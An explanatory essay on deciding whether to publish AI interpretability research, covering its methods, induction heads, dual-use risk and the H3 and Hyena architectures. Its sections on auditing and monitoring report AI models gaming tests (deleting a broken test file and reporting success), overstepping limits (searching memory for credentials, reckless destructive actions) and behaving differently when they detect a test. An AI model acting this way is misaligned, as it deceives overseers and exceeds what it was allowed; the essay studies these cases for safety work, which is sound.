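# Deciding which AI interpretability research to publish

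## What interpretability research is, and why publishing it is a question

Interpretability research explains the behaviour of neural networks by studying their internal workings. Its mechanistic branch tries to recover the algorithms a network has learned. Many researchers work on interpretability in the hope of making AI systems safer. The same understanding may help other people make AI systems more powerful, so anyone with a new finding has to decide whether to publish it, to whom, and when.

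### Why a trained network is a black box

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Developers choose the network's general layout and feed it a vast amount of text. An automatic procedure, rather than a person, then sets the parameters by repeatedly adjusting them so that the network gets a little better at predicting the next word. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described this to the interviewer Robert Wiblin in 2025 as telling a very flexible algorithm to "be a bit more like this data point next time". As a result, according to Nanda, people in machine learning tend to judge the output without thinking about what happens in the middle.

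"Black box" is a slightly misleading name for the product. A developer can open the file and read every parameter. The trouble is that the numbers come without labels, and nobody planned the structure they form. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, compares training to growing a plant: the grower picks the species, the water, the light and the trellis, and still cannot predict the exact shape. (Dario Amodei heads the AI company Anthropic, which runs one of the larger interpretability teams.)

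Sometimes the learned method surprises the people who trained the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, describes a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person might add and carry, but the network used a method built on Fourier transforms, which re-express numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect.

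### What interpretability researchers produce

The obvious way to interpret a neural network is one neuron at a time, and this partly worked in early research on image recognition. Researchers found a "car detector" neuron that responded when "wheel detector" neurons in an earlier layer fired. The approach works less well on language models, where most neurons respond to many unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping patterns. Much interpretability research develops ways around this problem.

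Probing starts from a concept that a human already has. A researcher who wants to know whether a network represents, say, the grammatical role of a word runs many sentences through it and records the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes. The researcher then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to read the grammatical role off those numbers. If the classifier does well, the information is present in the network. Sharkey and colleagues caution that this is a correlation, and the network may not use the information the probe finds.

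Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without first choosing a concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few patterns from a very long list. The patterns are called features, and the list is in effect a dictionary of the concepts in the model. Anthropic's researchers extracted over 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, including one for music genres that express discontent. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the dictionary is far from complete.

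Researchers can also use features to control a model's output. In steering, they strengthen or weaken a chosen pattern of activations while the model runs and observe how the output changes. When Anthropic strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

A circuit describes how several parts of a network work together to produce a behaviour. When a user asks one of Anthropic's models for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". A researcher can test each of these steps by interfering with it.

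Finally, researchers release software. TransformerLens, for example, is a library for inspecting what happens inside transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Many later findings may depend on such a library, although the library itself is not a finding about any particular model.

### What a finding looks like: the induction head

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer passes information between tokens through components called attention heads. At each position in the text, a head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and copies information from those with the largest weights. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic identified one unusually tidy kind of head in toy transformers with two layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied it in 34 transformers of various sizes.

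Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". An induction head raises the probability that the next word is "sat", because "sat" followed "cat" last time. Two heads in different layers produce this effect:

1. A head in the earlier layer copies into each token's record some information about the token just before it. The record for "sat" now includes the fact that "cat" preceded it.
2. At the second "cat", the induction head in the later layer gives most of its weight to the token whose record shows "cat" as its predecessor. That token is "sat".
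3. The induction head copies "sat" forward and makes it a more likely prediction.

In symbols, the rule is [A][B] … [A] → [B], and it holds whatever A and B are. The finding interested people because the network has learned a small general procedure, where one might have expected a table of memorised phrases. Because the rule is general, researchers can test for it by giving the model a sequence of random tokens twice, so that memorised phrases don't help, and checking which heads still attend to the right token and make it more likely.

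Olsson and colleagues went further and proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which they defined as a model's tendency to predict later tokens better than earlier ones because it has more text to go on. They measured it as the difference between the model's error on the 500th token of a text and its error on the 50th. Most of this ability appeared early in training, during the same short period when induction heads formed. When the team changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the ability appeared at that time too. Switching the heads off in small models removed much of the ability. For large models the team had mainly correlations, and they described that part of the case as medium in strength.

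The mechanism has held up well, but the larger claim has not. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) used a more common measure of in-context learning, how accurately a model performs a task after seeing ten worked examples in its prompt. Across 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, accuracy depended mostly on "function vector" heads, which carry a compact code for the task. In models above a billion parameters, switching off induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as much as switching off random heads. The two types are related, though, since many function-vector heads begin as induction heads early in training.

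Two other papers from the same year complicate these findings. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed at chance on an artificial sequence task when all their induction heads were switched off. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) identifies additional heads that copy whole concepts spanning several tokens. Researchers were therefore still working out how much induction heads matter, and for what, three years after the finding was published. A laboratory deciding whether to publish a finding has to judge its importance much earlier than that.

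### Why one finding can serve two ends

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Capabilities are what a system can do and how cheaply people can train and run it. Interpretability is relevant to alignment because tests of behaviour have limits. For example, a system that deceives its testers might give all the right answers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

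Interpretability findings can serve more than one purpose. Sharkey and colleagues list among the field's goals both monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition and improving how models are trained and run. The July 2023 post *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* observes that models nobody understands are harder to use, harder to improve and riskier to rely on. Better understanding helps with all three problems, but only the last is clearly about safety.

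The induction head is one example. Safety researchers learn from it one way a model can pick up a pattern from its prompt with no change to its parameters, which makes the model's behaviour after a long prompt harder to predict. Designers of new architectures learn about a specific operation that a good language model should be able to perform. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) reported in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* that two capabilities papers had already taken the induction-head work as a core motivation.

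When safety research unintentionally helps make AI more powerful or cheaper, that contribution is called a capabilities externality. The fact that such externalities can exist in principle is little evidence of their size. Developers have built very capable systems without understanding them, and Hobbhahn and Chan themselves thought that interpretability had so far led to very few capability gains.

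People in the field also use the word infohazard. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) notes that it has had two meanings: information that harms the person who hears it, and information that endangers many people if it spreads. The debate about interpretability concerns the second, so an infohazard here is true information whose spread raises the risk of harm to others, in particular by speeding up progress in AI capabilities.

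### How the question arose

Machine learning has long been an open field in which researchers usually share their papers and often their trained models. OpenAI departed from this custom on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in *Better language models and their implications*. It released a technical paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset because it feared people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. By May it had settled on a staged release, gradually publishing larger versions and sharing the largest with selected partners.

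A day after the announcement, the data scientist Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic specialists in language processing had reacted mostly badly. In early March the Partnership on AI, whose founding tenets include a commitment to open research, held a dinner with OpenAI at which guests acted as the review panel of an imaginary company. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley) describes a small survey taken afterwards, in which 20 researchers split between near-total openness, review before publication, and sharing within trusted groups.

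In 2019, people debated whether an AI laboratory should ever hold back a result, because they worried that malicious people would misuse a finished model. The debate did not cover interpretability. That changed when organisations devoted to alignment began to ask the same question about their own work. One of them, the company Conjecture, published a policy on 29 July 2022 with rules on who may know about which projects. The policy addressed what to do when alignment research turns up ways to build stronger AI.

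In the spring of 2023, two posts discussed whether to publish interpretability research. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, asked in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* whether the research should stay open indefinitely if it begins to succeed. On 21 April, the alignment researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked how much mechanistic interpretability research to publish, which kinds to publish, and whether its findings could advance capabilities faster than alignment. They also collected the opinions of several colleagues, who disagreed.

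### The order of the decision

A laboratory can start by asking how much publishing a finding would help alignment compared with what would happen otherwise, including the chance that somebody else soon finds the same thing. This difference is the counterfactual effect of publication. The laboratory then makes the same comparison for capabilities and checks for other harms, such as developers training their models against a published test for deception.

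To use these estimates, a laboratory needs a publication threshold, the point at which the expected harm is large enough, relative to the expected benefit, to withhold or restrict the finding. Researchers set this threshold at very different levels.

A laboratory can also choose something between full publication and secrecy. Differential publishing means matching the size and kind of audience to the risk of the finding. Research closure is stricter, with a committed group sharing findings freely among its members but not with outsiders. The laboratory has to pick a form of release and someone to review the choice. The last step is to try the procedure on a few particular cases, which is the only way to find out whether it gives usable answers.

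## Estimating what publication does for alignment

Most arguments that interpretability research helps alignment rest on the rule of thumb that the better people understand a black box, the easier it is to align. The argument has three steps.

1. Developers do not choose a network's goals directly, so training may produce goals that nobody intended. Someone who sees only the network's outputs may never notice.
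2. Inspecting the network's internals can reveal such a goal.
3. Developers who know about the goal can correct it, or can use the evidence to justify stopping.

The benefit disappears if any of the three steps fails. Even when all three hold, they are a reason to do the research but not necessarily to publish it, because publishing some findings adds little.

### Does opacity hide unintended goals?

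Amodei says that testing a model for deceit by talking to it is like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answers might be informative, but nobody would rely on them. He adds that opacity contributes to the dispute about whether the danger is real. Researchers cannot observe a model thinking deceitful thoughts, so they fall back on theoretical arguments, which some people find compelling and others laughable.

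Testers find many problems from behaviour alone. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic. People noticed this from its behaviour, worked out the causes by informal analysis, and fixed the problem by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, none of this involved analysing circuits or features. Potts is enthusiastic about interpretability, but he concluded that he still had no safety success story to point to.

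The case for this step has become stronger since then. Many testers rely on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also notes OpenAI's finding that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their important computation without writing it out, testers will catch less by reading the chain of thought.

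### Can inspection find them?

Researchers test this step with an auditing game. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, written by another researcher about one of the field's founders, describes an early version at OpenAI. One player modifies an image classifier so that, for instance, it labels pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. The other has to work out what the first player changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the pictures the classifier mislabels.

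Anthropic ran a game like this on a language model in 2025. A red team deliberately gave the model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and several blue teams tried to find it. According to Amodei, multiple blue teams succeeded, and some of them used interpretability productively. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much interpretability helped. Measuring that would require comparing auditors with and without interpretability tools on the same model.

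Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) later made this comparison in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained two copies of a language model as a pair. One copy turns an activation into an English description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activation, but training doesn't force every detail to be true.

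The team then tried the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motivation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes dozens of odd behaviours that resulted, including putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. Automated auditors had to find the motivation behind them. According to the news site Noqta (2026), auditors using the method succeeded 12 to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors without it. The method made success at least four times as likely, but auditors using it still failed at least 85% of the time. The test was also easier than a real audit, because there was definitely something to find.

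Developers have begun to use these tools on models they are about to release. Anthropic experimented with several of them when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6, and went further with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The Mythos Preview system card, which reports Anthropic's tests of the model, has about thirty pages on the model's internals.

As part of this work, the researchers monitored the model during training. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and picked out features for worrying concepts, including deception and reward hacking (getting a high score by a route the developers did not intend). They sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and flagged any in which one of these features peaked in the 99th percentile of a comparison set. A Claude-based system grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded uninteresting ones, such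 as those where the model was only reading about the concept. People then read the worst of the rest.

In one transcript, a coding task involved deleting files, but a bug left the model without a deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The solution was valid, so a check on the output alone might well have passed it. Anthropic worried that rewarding such an episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions.

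The system card also has figures for evaluation awareness, meaning signs that the model represents its situation as a test. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, good test results are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The researchers removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing, then applied an activation verbaliser, the describing half of the pair explained above, at the start of each of the model's turns. They found no evaluation awareness in 83.0% of turns and some in 7.6%, while 9.4% were ambiguous. In most of the turns with evaluation awareness, the model's own text did not mention a test. The researchers found seven instances of evaluation awareness in about 2,700 turns of ordinary coding work inside the company.

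These figures depend heavily on the verbaliser, which Anthropic warns can invent details. A separate probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. The verbaliser was also an earlier version of Mythos Preview. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a similar problem with the assessment of another Anthropic model, where the evaluators' agreement may reflect shared assumptions because most of them come from the same model family.

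Neel Nanda has argued that interpretability will not reliably find deception in very advanced AI. He used to think it was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one. He now thinks this belief applies a double standard, because people rightly point out that a deceptive model can fake its outputs but fail to ask whether their view of its internals is any more trustworthy. Superposition and the errors in the best current tools would prevent confident conclusions even if models never tried to hide anything. Nanda does not expect either interpretability or behavioural tests to be highly reliable against a superintelligence, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He still wants to use interpretability alongside behavioural tests, because the two should make different mistakes. He is also unsure of his forecast, particularly if AI systems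 come to do much of the research.

The Mythos Preview assessment illustrates his point well. In one transcript, the model deleted a test file that its own change had broken, and reported success. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned a grader on about a tenth of the tokens. The sparse autoencoder had no feature for this, so an auditor with only that tool would have missed it. Anthropic suspects the autoencoder may have been too small to learn such a feature.

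A better autoencoder would not remove every difficulty. Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, quotes the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who argues that a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power need not be planning to do so when somebody inspects it, but may still take the opportunity when one arises. Similarly, a factory cleaning robot need not have a plan for the jungle.

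### Can developers act on what they find?

Anthropic reports that it fixed some of the training problems its monitoring exposed. It did not use the features it monitored as a training signal, because a model trained against a detector may learn to evade it.

Interpretability can also correct a test result without correcting the model. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* cites an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a suspicious misalignment score of 0% in an evaluation. When researchers subtracted a pattern associated with evaluation awareness from its activations, the score rose to 8%. A similar experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly cooperation with users who wanted to do harm. The rate was still lower than the ordinary rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These results give a better estimate of how a model will behave outside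 a test, but developers still have to find a way to improve that behaviour.

Evidence from a model's internals might help stop a release by persuading people whom theoretical arguments don't. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that its internals indicated awareness that the actions were transgressive. That evidence makes an innocent mistake a less likely explanation. Its value depends on whether anyone with the authority to stop a release would do so because of it.

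### Where more insight does not help

Someone could know all the parts of a model and still not know whether it is dangerous. Charbel-Raphaël imagines finding a feature that responds to guns. The model might be dangerous, or it might just recognise guns. A model can also represent the concept of lying without lying to anyone. Some behaviour also depends on things outside the network. For example, if a system follows a recipe book, inspecting its parameters won't reveal the recipe.

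In a comment on the same post, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that for mechanistic work to settle whether a model is deceptive, researchers would need to be able to pick almost any part of the network at random and account for 90% of the optimisation that went into it. Roughly, this means that an AI built from their understanding should work as well as the original would have with 90% of its training compute. For a model with a trillion parameters, he expected the explanation to take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. He estimated that well-known work on curve detectors (neurons in image models that respond to curves) reached less than 10% on this scale.

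The parts may be easier to understand than people thought when he wrote that. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi discusses a claim by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire that researchers had misread much of the evidence for superposition, and that most neurons in large models have one main job. Cammarata's preliminary estimate, by his own way of counting, was that this is true of about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B. thezvi calls this an important update but warns that it does not mean interpretability will soon be solved. Even a correct label for every neuron would not solve the problem of the gun feature.

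Understanding also does not guarantee control. In one Mythos Preview transcript, the model lacked the credentials for a task and searched another program's memory for them while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Strengthening the feature made the model refuse, although its label suggests that this would encourage the search. Weakening the feature also reduced the search, because the model used ordinary means instead. In other settings, moderate strengthening increased misbehaviour and greater strengthening reduced it. Anthropic interprets the feature as carrying both the idea of the bad action and a negative connotation. Someone who had only the label could easily have adjusted the feature in the wrong direction.

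An explanation may also hold only for the data that produced it. A sleeper agent is a model that misbehaves when a particular trigger appears and otherwise looks normal. Charbel-Raphaël points out that a sparse autoencoder trained on text without the trigger would not find a deception feature. He makes a related complaint about a well-known circuit in the smallest version of GPT-2. The circuit explains why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" as the next word in a certain kind of sentence, but not why those two names were the candidates, and it covers only a single token.

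Finally, a simpler method may work better. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team moved during 2025 from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific safety problems, using experiments to measure progress. The team had reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks (practical uses of the features). Anthropic's researchers similarly struggled to trace changes in Mythos Preview's misbehaviour during training to particular features, but in some cases they found the cause by searching the training data for key phrases.

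Some results point the other way. Charbel-Raphaël mentions a claim by a group called Sieve that sparse autoencoders beat other methods at controlling a model on a real task. The prompts were often longer than 10,000 tokens, and at that length even strong models ignored written instructions. So a reviewer has to judge a method on the particular task it is used for.

### Judging findings that have no application yet

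In 2023, Charbel-Raphaël thought that anything people wanted to do with interpretability could probably be done better without it. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied that this was the wrong way to reason about new science, because nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone understood it. He thought interpretability was the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, which safety by design would require. He agreed that too many junior researchers were probably going into the field.

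Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind gave a more practical defence. He saw interpretability as a bet on producing new capacities that alignment methods could use, such as a way to check what topics a model is internally "thinking about" while it answers. He did not expect to predict which capacities would matter, but he liked to try the methods on practical tasks, since a researcher who has misunderstood the model will fail at the task.

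Charbel-Raphaël later reviewed his own post and conceded that sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected and that a simple probe had detected sleeper agents surprisingly well. He also thought he had been dismissive about the value of scientific understanding. He kept his main practical claim, that he could not name a mechanistic technique that beat more ordinary methods on a realistic task other than interpretability itself. He also thought auditing a model for deception was much simpler without interpretability.

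Ngo's argument is a good reason to fund basic research. It is less useful for judging a single paper, because it applies equally to every paper in the field, including those that will never matter. Reviewers can still learn from it that a paper may have some benefit even without an application. They may also see fewer papers with no application, since Lindsey describes a shift at Anthropic, like the one at Google DeepMind, towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Reviewers can check the claims such papers make.

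### Separating the research from its publication

Suppose a laboratory already has a finding. Let V(publish) be the expected benefit to alignment if it publishes now, and V(hold) the expected benefit if it does not. The counterfactual effect of publishing is then

V(publish) − V(hold).

V(hold) is often large because it includes everything the laboratory itself does with the finding, what it shares privately, and what happens after somebody else discovers the same thing. When Anthropic found the missing deletion tool through its monitoring, it could repair its training scenario whether or not anyone outside knew, so the benefit of that repair doesn't count in favour of publishing.

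The benefit of publishing also depends on how soon someone else would publish the same method. Amodei says that Anthropic found sparse autoencoders useful in parallel with other researchers. If ten outside groups would use a method that somebody else would publish in six months anyway, publishing it now gains about sixty group-months of use, plus whatever those groups build on it in that time. That may be well worth having, but it is much less than the method's total value.

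A finding that a laboratory keeps private has no effect on models the laboratory does not control. If only one developer can carry out a useful audit, the others release their models without it, so the benefit of publishing a working audit depends on whether other developers would adopt it. Amodei wants governments to require companies to disclose how they test models before release, including how they use interpretability, partly so that companies can learn from one another.

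### Who has to see the finding?

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* by Hobbhahn and Chan gives several reasons for publishing. Some of those reasons depend on reaching a much larger audience than others do.

The most direct benefit of publishing is coordination. If alignment is hard, many people will have to combine partial solutions, which is difficult when they can't see each other's work. This applies even to minor results. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) contains preliminary findings, some of which the team never expects to turn into papers. The team asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. But Hobbhahn and Chan think that most of a project's direct benefit comes from a relatively small community working on similar topics, and a private draft could reach many of those people.

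Private sharing would not reach newcomers, who don't know whom to ask. People outside the main laboratories depend on public papers to learn the methods, and employers and funders first notice them through their own publications. Publication also gives work legitimacy, because academics usually need a formal paper before they count something as research. These benefits are real, but some go to the author's career and help alignment only indirectly.

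Publication also makes the field grow. In the comments on the post, someone who teaches mathematics students at the University of Melbourne argued that academics will publish something in any case, and that it might as well be interpretability. But James Payor thought people overestimated the value of publishing widely compared with sharing inside a local group, and that Anthropic's much-admired work on transformer circuits should not have been public. Another commenter replied that such work could draw many good researchers into the field, which would be a huge benefit if it did.

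This argument was probably stronger in 2023 than it is now. By 2025, several major AI companies had interpretability teams, and specialised companies, nonprofits and academic groups were also working on interpretability. One more paper does less to grow a field that large. Growing the field is also worth less if, as Charbel-Raphaël and Ngo both suspected, some of the recruits would have done more good elsewhere.

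The remaining benefit is feedback. Hobbhahn and Chan observe that researchers who know they will publish take more care to make their findings robust, and that other people can then criticise them. For example, because the induction-head work was public, other groups could test its larger claim, and their results weakened it considerably. Charbel-Raphaël cites similar checks, which found that several popular methods for explaining image models were misleading. A small circle of colleagues can also catch mistakes, but they may share the assumptions that caused them. Feedback is most beneficial for findings that people will rely on for safety, because an unnoticed error in those would do the most damage.

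### Tools that improve through use

A commenter called 1a3orn, replying to Soares's post *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, argued that people underestimate the harm of secrecy because they picture interpretability as a theoretical science, where a small closed group might find the one big insight that solves the problem. But interpretability also produces tools, which get better because people use them. Modern cars came from many small improvements to the first ones. PyTorch, a popular open-source library for building neural networks, improved because thousands of people complained, corrected a line of documentation, added an option or rewrote a component.

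On this view, success might look like an excellent interpretability package that everyone who uses PyTorch also uses. 1a3orn accepted that this would probably advance capabilities, but still preferred it. Of two possible worlds five years from now, he would choose the one where capabilities are six months further along and everyone can look inside their models. He also said that he might have the wrong picture, and that the truth must be some mixture of the two views.

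The argument is convincing for software. A library needs users with different models and problems, most of which the developers of a private tool will not encounter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released training code for their autoencoders, and trained examples for popular open models, so outsiders can find failures that Anthropic's own models don't produce. The argument is much weaker for a finding such as "this head copies the token that came next last time", because having more users doesn't make a finding more accurate, although a few critics may show where it fails.

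A compromise is to share research privately among several organisations, as Soares suggested. This would give a tool more users than a single laboratory could, but would still exclude outsiders who might report bugs after trying it on unusual models. Payor objected to the hope behind the argument on different grounds, saying that people may build an AI out of well-understood components and still not understand the AI. Wide use improves a tool, but somebody still has to use it for safety. Better tools may also help people make models more capable, possibly in proportion to the improvement, and the laboratory has to estimate that effect separately.

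### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer cannot measure the benefit of a paper to alignment, but can usually answer most of these questions about it.

1. **What could somebody do with this that they cannot do now?** The answer should name a person and a task, such as "an auditor could detect a backdoor without the trigger". If the only answer is that people would understand models better, the paper is basic research, with a small chance of a large benefit.
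2. **What is the best simple method for the same task?** The authors should have tried prompting, an ordinary probe and a search of the training data, and should report how much their method gains over the best of them.
3. **Where does the explanation stop working?** One model and one kind of prompt are weak evidence. It is better if the authors tried another model family and looked for inputs that break the explanation.
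4. **If it is a detector, how often does it miss a planted problem?** Without this number, nobody knows what a clean result is worth.
5. **What can a developer do after a positive result?** Possible answers include repairing a training scenario, discounting a test score and delaying a release. "Adjust the feature" is an answer only if the authors have tried it at several strengths.
6. **Who has to read the paper for the benefit to arrive?** If the reviewer can write down twenty names that cover most of it, wide publication adds little. If the list is "every developer" or "people we have never heard of", it may add a lot.
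7. **When would somebody else publish the same thing?** Known competitors working on the problem, or a method that follows obviously from earlier papers, suggest months.
8. **Would outside use improve it?** For a tool, the reviewer should ask whether the authors will release working code and whether anyone will maintain it. A paper that describes a tool without releasing it gives up most of the benefit that 1a3orn had in mind.

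## Estimating what publication does for capabilities

A laboratory can estimate the effect on capabilities in the same way as the benefit to alignment. If C is the expected state of AI capabilities, the effect of publishing is

C(publish) − C(hold).

AI developers would make nearly all of their future progress without the paper, so that progress appears in both terms. The reviewer is looking for improvements that developers would miss or reach later if the paper weren't published.

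### Three routes to a stronger model

Hobbhahn and Chan describe three ways in which interpretability research could produce such an improvement.

The first is direct. Somebody changes a network to make it easier to interpret, and the change also improves its performance. In 2023 Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no case of this happening. The closest was SoLU, a change to the way a transformer's neurons respond, which made the neurons easier to interpret with almost no loss in performance. Potts offers a better candidate, register tokens, which are blank extra tokens that give an image model somewhere to store intermediate results. He credits their discovery with improving vision transformers.

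A finding can also motivate an improvement by someone other than the interpretability researchers who made it. A designer learns from the finding which operation a good model has to perform, and builds that operation into a new architecture. Induction heads are the standard example.

Finally, a tool can speed up ordinary development. Hobbhahn and Chan imagine a developer fine-tuning a model to have some property. Each round of adjustment would take less time if the developer could check directly whether the network had learned the relevant concept. Potts gives a real example from 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus invented a method for attributing an image classifier's output to its input and used it to find a classifier that set a new record on ImageNet, a standard test. A more recent case may be Anthropic's discovery, while monitoring Mythos Preview, that a deletion tool was missing. Repairing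 a broken training task probably reduces wasted training as well as the bad habits the task can teach.

These routes leave different amounts of evidence. An architecture paper cites the work that motivated it, so people can find cases of the second kind by reading references, but an engineer who uses a probe to debug a training run usually publishes nothing. The known cases therefore probably understate how much tools contribute.

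### From induction heads to H3

The best-documented case begins with the large amount of computation transformers need to process long texts. Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length.

A state space model avoids this by keeping a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updating it at each token:

xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

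Here uᵢ is the current input, xᵢ is the state, yᵢ is the output, and training sets the matrices A, B, C and D. The computation grows almost in proportion to the length of the text. In 2022 these models did very well on audio and time series but worse than transformers on language. Researchers didn't know whether attention had some ability that these models lacked or people had put far more work into tuning transformers.

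*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used two artificial tasks to look for a missing ability. In the first, named after the induction head, a special marker appears twice in a sequence of 30 tokens, and the model has to give the token that followed it the first time. In the second, associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and should answer "2". The paper cites Olsson and colleagues for the claim that the ability to do variants of these tasks accounts for most in-context learning.

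Each score is the percentage of correct answers from a small two-layer model trained on that task. S4D and Gated State Spaces were existing state space designs, and H3 was the new one.

| Design | Induction-head task | Associative recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

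Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs were bad at two things: remembering a token that came after a particular event, and comparing tokens from different places in the sequence. They designed H3 to do both. Like attention, an H3 layer computes three versions of its input, called Q, K and V, and combines them as

Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V),

where ⊙ means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry. Suppose the text contains the pair "a 3" and later another "a".

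1. The shift component keeps a record of the last few tokens. When the model reads "3", the record includes the "a" just before it.
2. The inner multiplication lets "3" through because the previous token was "a".
3. The diagonal component stores "3" for the rest of the sequence.
4. The outer multiplication releases "3" when the current token is "a" again.

An induction head records the preceding token and later matches against it. H3 does the same with components that require less compute.

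The team then tested whether this helped with real text. They trained models of about 125 million parameters on 50 billion tokens of web pages and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The transformer scored 20.6, Gated State Spaces 24.0 and S4D 24.9. H3 scored 21.0, which closed most of the gap between the other two state space models and the transformer.

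A hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest scored 19.6, which beat the transformer. A similar hybrid using Gated State Spaces, an older design, scored 19.8. H3's advantage over Gated State Spaces was therefore 3.0 points without attention but only 0.2 with it. The part of H3's design that came from studying induction heads seems to matter much less if a developer is willing to keep a couple of attention layers.

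Fu and colleagues scaled the hybrid to 2.7 billion parameters. It reached a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large collection of text, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. This comparison is less controlled than the small-scale one, because another group had trained GPT-Neo. At 1.3 billion parameters, the hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer.

### From H3 to Hyena

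Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalised the design in *Hyena Hierarchy*. They made the earlier work's associative recall task harder and added tasks such as counting, arithmetic and finding the most common token. They called the collection "mechanistic design" benchmarks and used it to choose among architectures.

From these tasks they drew three properties that they thought explained attention's success. The operation it applies depends on the input. It has no extra parameters for longer texts. And it can relate any two positions, however far apart. A Hyena layer has all three but never builds the full table of comparisons. It starts with one projection of the input, v, and then alternates between two cheap steps:

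z¹ = v

zⁿ⁺¹ = xⁿ ⊙ (hⁿ ∗ zⁿ), for n = 1 to N

The symbol ∗ stands for a convolution, which mixes information across positions using a learned filter hⁿ that is as long as the text. The layer then multiplies the result by xⁿ, another projection of the input. For a text of length L, the amount of computation grows with L log L, compared with L² for attention. H3 is the case N = 2 with a particular kind of filter.

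An architecture that passes a short recall test can still fail a longer one. H3 solved associative recall with 20 tokens but scored only 0.6% with 131,000. On the longer test, a two-layer Hyena model scored 97.2%, and no other attention-free design scored above 2.3%.

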